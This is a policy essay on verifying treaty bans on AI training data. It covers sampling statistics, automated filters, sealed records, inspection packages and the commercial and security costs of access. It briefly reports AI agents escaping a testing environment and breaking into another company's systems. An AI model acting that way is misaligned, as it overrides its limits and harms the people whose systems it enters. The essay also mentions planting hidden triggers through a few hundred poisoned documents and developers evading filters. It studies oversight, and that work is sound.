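Ten readers could finish 30,000 documents in two and a half weeks. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit, and that many people would need about 20 years to read the amount in the last row.

Even if a verifier checks 30,000 documents and finds no banned ones, the collection could still hold almost a million of them, and about 250 can be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model.

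The same sample gives away the data mixture if readers can tell where each document came from. For a source that supplies 10% of the documents, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 30,000) ≈ 0.0017

or 0.17 percentage points. A rival would rarely need to know the share more precisely than that.

Sampling by source group avoids this. The verifier draws a fixed number of documents from each group regardless of its size, such as 3,000 each from web pages, code, academic papers and seven others. The sample shows which groups exist and what they contain but hides each group's share of the training data. The proofs that link documents to the sealed record would also have to hide each group's size, because a Merkle proof gets longer as a collection grows.

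Hiding each group's share of the collection can make banned material harder to find. Suppose one document in 10,000 is banned and all the banned documents are in a single group. If that group makes up 1% of the collection, one in 100 of its documents is banned, and 3,000 draws from it will almost certainly find some. If it makes up half the collection, only one in 5,000 is banned, and the chance of finding any falls to 45%. A simple random sample of the whole collection, with the same total number of draws across all groups, would have a 95% chance in both cases.

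The verifier can draw more documents from the groups it suspects, but this is a gamble. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested a similar approach to auditing fine-tuning. Their system reruns selected training steps and picks more of those whose logs look unusual. Compared with picking steps at random, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the trainer had changed the learning rate, which controls how much each step adjusts the weights. When the trainer had skipped steps, which left hardly any trace in the logs, the audit took 38% longer.

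### What has to be automated?

If a few hundred documents can make a difference, a program has to search the whole collection. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows that such a search can be cheap. It describes training models with 6.9 billion weights on data stripped of text related to dangerous biology. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks. A small language model could then judge the rest, using less than 1% as much computing as the training. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip per hour.

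The harder problem is handling the documents that the programs flag. Together, the two programs removed about 5% of the documents in the midtraining data. At that rate, they would flag 500 million documents in a collection of 10 billion, which is more than people could check.

A treaty could avoid most of that reading by banning whatever an agreed filter flags, instead of "attack code" or "dangerous biology" in general. The developer would run the filter and delete everything it flagged. The verifier would then run the same filter on the sealed data, and a single flagged document would be a violation, so nobody would need to argue about what the document meant.

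The filter would have to be strict. *DETER* (2026) reports that a medical-text filter set to balance missed documents against wrongly removed ones would have left in 15% of the medical documents. It also reports that a model quickly gets better at predicting text on a filtered subject when even a few documents get through. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that even a poor classifier can make a good filter for large models if developers set it to catch nearly everything. A strict filter also deletes harmless text. The *Deep Ignorance* models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology, but a company that builds tools for biologists would lose more.

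A developer that knows the filter can rewrite banned text until it passes, so the verifier also needs a second program that it keeps secret until the developer has sealed the data. This program could look for unusual patterns, such as biological sequences encoded as ordinary words, and people would read some of what it flagged. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the statistics of the text match the kind of data the developer declared, and having a capable AI model inspect it. The verifier would then have to keep that model secret, because a developer that obtained it could practise evading it.

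A program should also check limits on how much of a certain kind of data developers may use. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, mentions a rule limiting code to 5% of a model's training data. Inspectors could check this with a few thousand random documents, but they would learn the actual share of code. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a way to avoid this for fine-tuning, in which the developer proves that it stayed under the limit for each category without revealing the examples.

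These programs have to run where neither side can cheat. In Shavit's design, the developer first hands over only hashes, then loads the data onto a small, isolated group of chips that both sides trust. A neutral custodian could run the machine instead. In *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), Lycklama, Viand and colleagues use cryptography to let several computers run an audit together without any of them seeing the data. They warn that the audit's answer can leak information, so the parties still have to choose the questions carefully.

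### Three packages

A custody regime could combine these tools in many ways. The table compares three packages, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Package | Would catch | Would miss | Main cost | Who would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records, opened only on suspicion | Later changes to the record; banned data in a run that someone reports | Banned data that nobody suspects; data left out of the record | Evidence for copyright suits | Developers with pirated sources; a state that expects its rival to cheat |
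| Automated checks for a few hazards, with rare supervised reading | Listed pathogen sequences, known attack code and close variants | Well-disguised or unlisted material; data left out of the record | Building a machine both states trust | Developers of security and biology tools; either state, until it has examined the machine |
| Full access | Most banned data in declared runs, and forbidden training methods | Secret runs, and runs too small to report | All four costs, above all espionage | Both states' security services; developers that keep their models closed |

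Sealed records cost little to keep, since 10 trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes prototype software that signs a record of a model's data and training and detects later changes, though so far it handles only images and tables.

Opening the record is harder. *Article X*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, would let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours if a majority of the treaty's executive council agreed. Both the accusing and the accused state would have to approve the inspectors, and each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty have gone unused, and the same could happen under a data treaty that relied on accusations, so inspectors should also open a few records at random.

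A developer may agree to show outsiders very little, even when something has clearly gone wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

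An inspector who opens a record may also want to rerun part of the training to check that the record matches the model. In an example by Xia and colleagues, rerunning 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of including a single altered step and a 41% chance of including at least one of ten. To raise the 41% to 95%, the inspector would have to rerun about a quarter of the steps. The inspector also needs the data and saved weights for each step, so a rival acting as inspector should do the rerun only on a machine it can't copy from.

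The middle package looks like the best trade-off for hazards that a program can recognise. A state could run it at home first, so that officials and developers can find the program's mistakes before a rival sees anything. Chinese companies already search samples of their data with keywords and classifiers. Using it between rivals will take longer. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan includes a data centre that both sides have checked and that runs programs without exposing the data.

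*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed draft of the full-access package. Before starting any training run above 10²² operations, a government would have to report it and submit all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take data away, and logs would show what the treaty's staff had opened. But the treaty's technical body would share information about declared runs with both governments, and either country's inspectors could stop the other's training by refusing to sign.

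That would be a great deal to ask of developers in exchange for a ban on attack code. It makes more sense in the draft treaty, which also forbids training above 10²⁴ operations, about the number used in the first stage of training the larger Olmo 3 model. If nobody may train a more powerful model, a recipe for training one loses much of its commercial value. If a data ban let developers keep competing, the recipe would keep that value, and developers would resist full access much harder.

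### Do published proposals count these costs?

Most published proposals are mainly about chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include inspectors at data centres and four include cryptographic proof of training, but the comparison has no category for what the training data contains and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Scher and Thiergart's report similarly focuses on the location of chips, the size of training runs and the testing of models.

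Scher's later paper covers data more fully. It lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including reviews of training data and records that a company must show on request. For monitoring declared companies, Scher prefers automated reviews, with people involved only when necessary. He ranks the methods by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, including loss of privacy.

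These proposals mostly name the secrets at risk and suggest ways to protect them, but don't estimate what a leak would cost. Shavit lists his system's running costs as lost chip time, storage, and the computing needed for checks. The superintelligence draft says that training data may contain trade secrets, health records and classified information, but its notes mention the United States' duty to pay compensation only in connection with chips.

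Leaving out these costs makes full access look cheaper than it is and hides possible trades. Goyal and colleagues tested how far more queries or more computing could make up for auditors having less access to a model. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, queries and computing mattered more than access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's answers, access was decisive. They didn't test inspections of training data, but similar trades seem possible. A developer that won't let inspectors read its files could instead offer a faster machine and more time for automated searches.

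### Terms that change the price

A verifier could wait to read samples until six months or a year after a model's release, when rivals have probably matched much of what the recipe achieved. Sealing and automated checks would still have to happen before release, or the ban would come too late to stop a dangerous model. Waiting would not protect military files or users' chats, which can stay sensitive for decades.

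States usually insist on inspecting each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties did the checking themselves in 58 of the 61 two-state arms-control verification arrangements it studied. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) notes that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years to watch the trucks leaving it. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a factory in Utah. Equal inspection rights over AI would burden the United States more, because American developers keep more of their best models secret. The United States might therefore want something else in return, such as Chinese cooperation in finding undeclared data centres.

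Joining would be cheaper for developers if a law barred the use of the verifier's findings, and of records made only for the regime, in private copyright suits. This would matter most for sealed records, for which copyright liability is the largest domestic cost.

A government could promise to compensate developers for leaks. In an earlier example, a rival would have to spend $8 million to find a good data mixture for a $100 million training run. If an inspection has a one-in-twenty chance of leaking that mixture to one rival, the expected loss is $400,000, which a government could easily insure. Insuring against a leak of a leading model's weights would be harder, and money would not make up for a lost military advantage.

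Armed forces will not let a rival read their files, but exempting military data from inspection would give a cheat somewhere to hide banned material. The treaty could require developers to include exempt files in the sealed record and run the automated check on them at a military site, releasing only a pass or fail result. It could also cap the exempt share. The superintelligence draft takes a similar approach to sensitive data centres, which could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

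The draft sets its reporting threshold at 10²² operations, which 16 H100 chips, costing around $500,000 in 2025, could perform in about a week. That exempts hobbyists but not the Allen Institute, whose smaller Olmo 3 model took about 25 times as much computing. A data treaty could set a higher threshold for training from scratch.

Fine-tuning needs a different rule. In one test, *Deep Ignorance* tried to restore the missing biology to its filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens. This took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly 1/800 of the draft's reporting threshold. The filtered models resisted this better than the others tested, but a compute threshold alone would let anyone try it unobserved. The treaty could instead cover all later training of any model that was large enough to report in the first place, at least while its original developer controls it.

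### Is an affordable regime too weak to matter?

The obvious objection is that states will accept only the checks they know how to beat. All three packages examine the data a developer declares. A state can still train a model on banned material at a secret site, or fine-tune a declared model there. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable as the number needed for a violation falls, and fine-tuning needs very few. The regime could do harm if it led a government to believe wrongly that its rival was complying.

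Supporters can reply that even an imperfect check can make cheating harder. A developer that cheats has to keep a false record, train in secret and trust everyone involved to stay quiet. If the regime had a 20% chance of exposing this each year, it would have a 67% chance of doing so within five years. The sealed record would also remain available for better programs to search. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make checks credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets, which would also make stronger checks more acceptable to them.

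The reply works better for slow violations than for fast ones. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, inspections have to deter a cheat who may succeed before being caught. A 67% chance of discovery over five years would do little to deter a state if fine-tuning gives it what it wants in a week. It is a stronger deterrent for a company that sells its model for years and could face fines or lose customers.

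The case for a ban also depends on the kind of data. A ban on a short list of pathogen sequences could be worth having even with modest checks, because few developers need those sequences and a program can check for exact matches. Attack code is a worse candidate because it is hard to define and Moonshot's model remained good at hacking without it.
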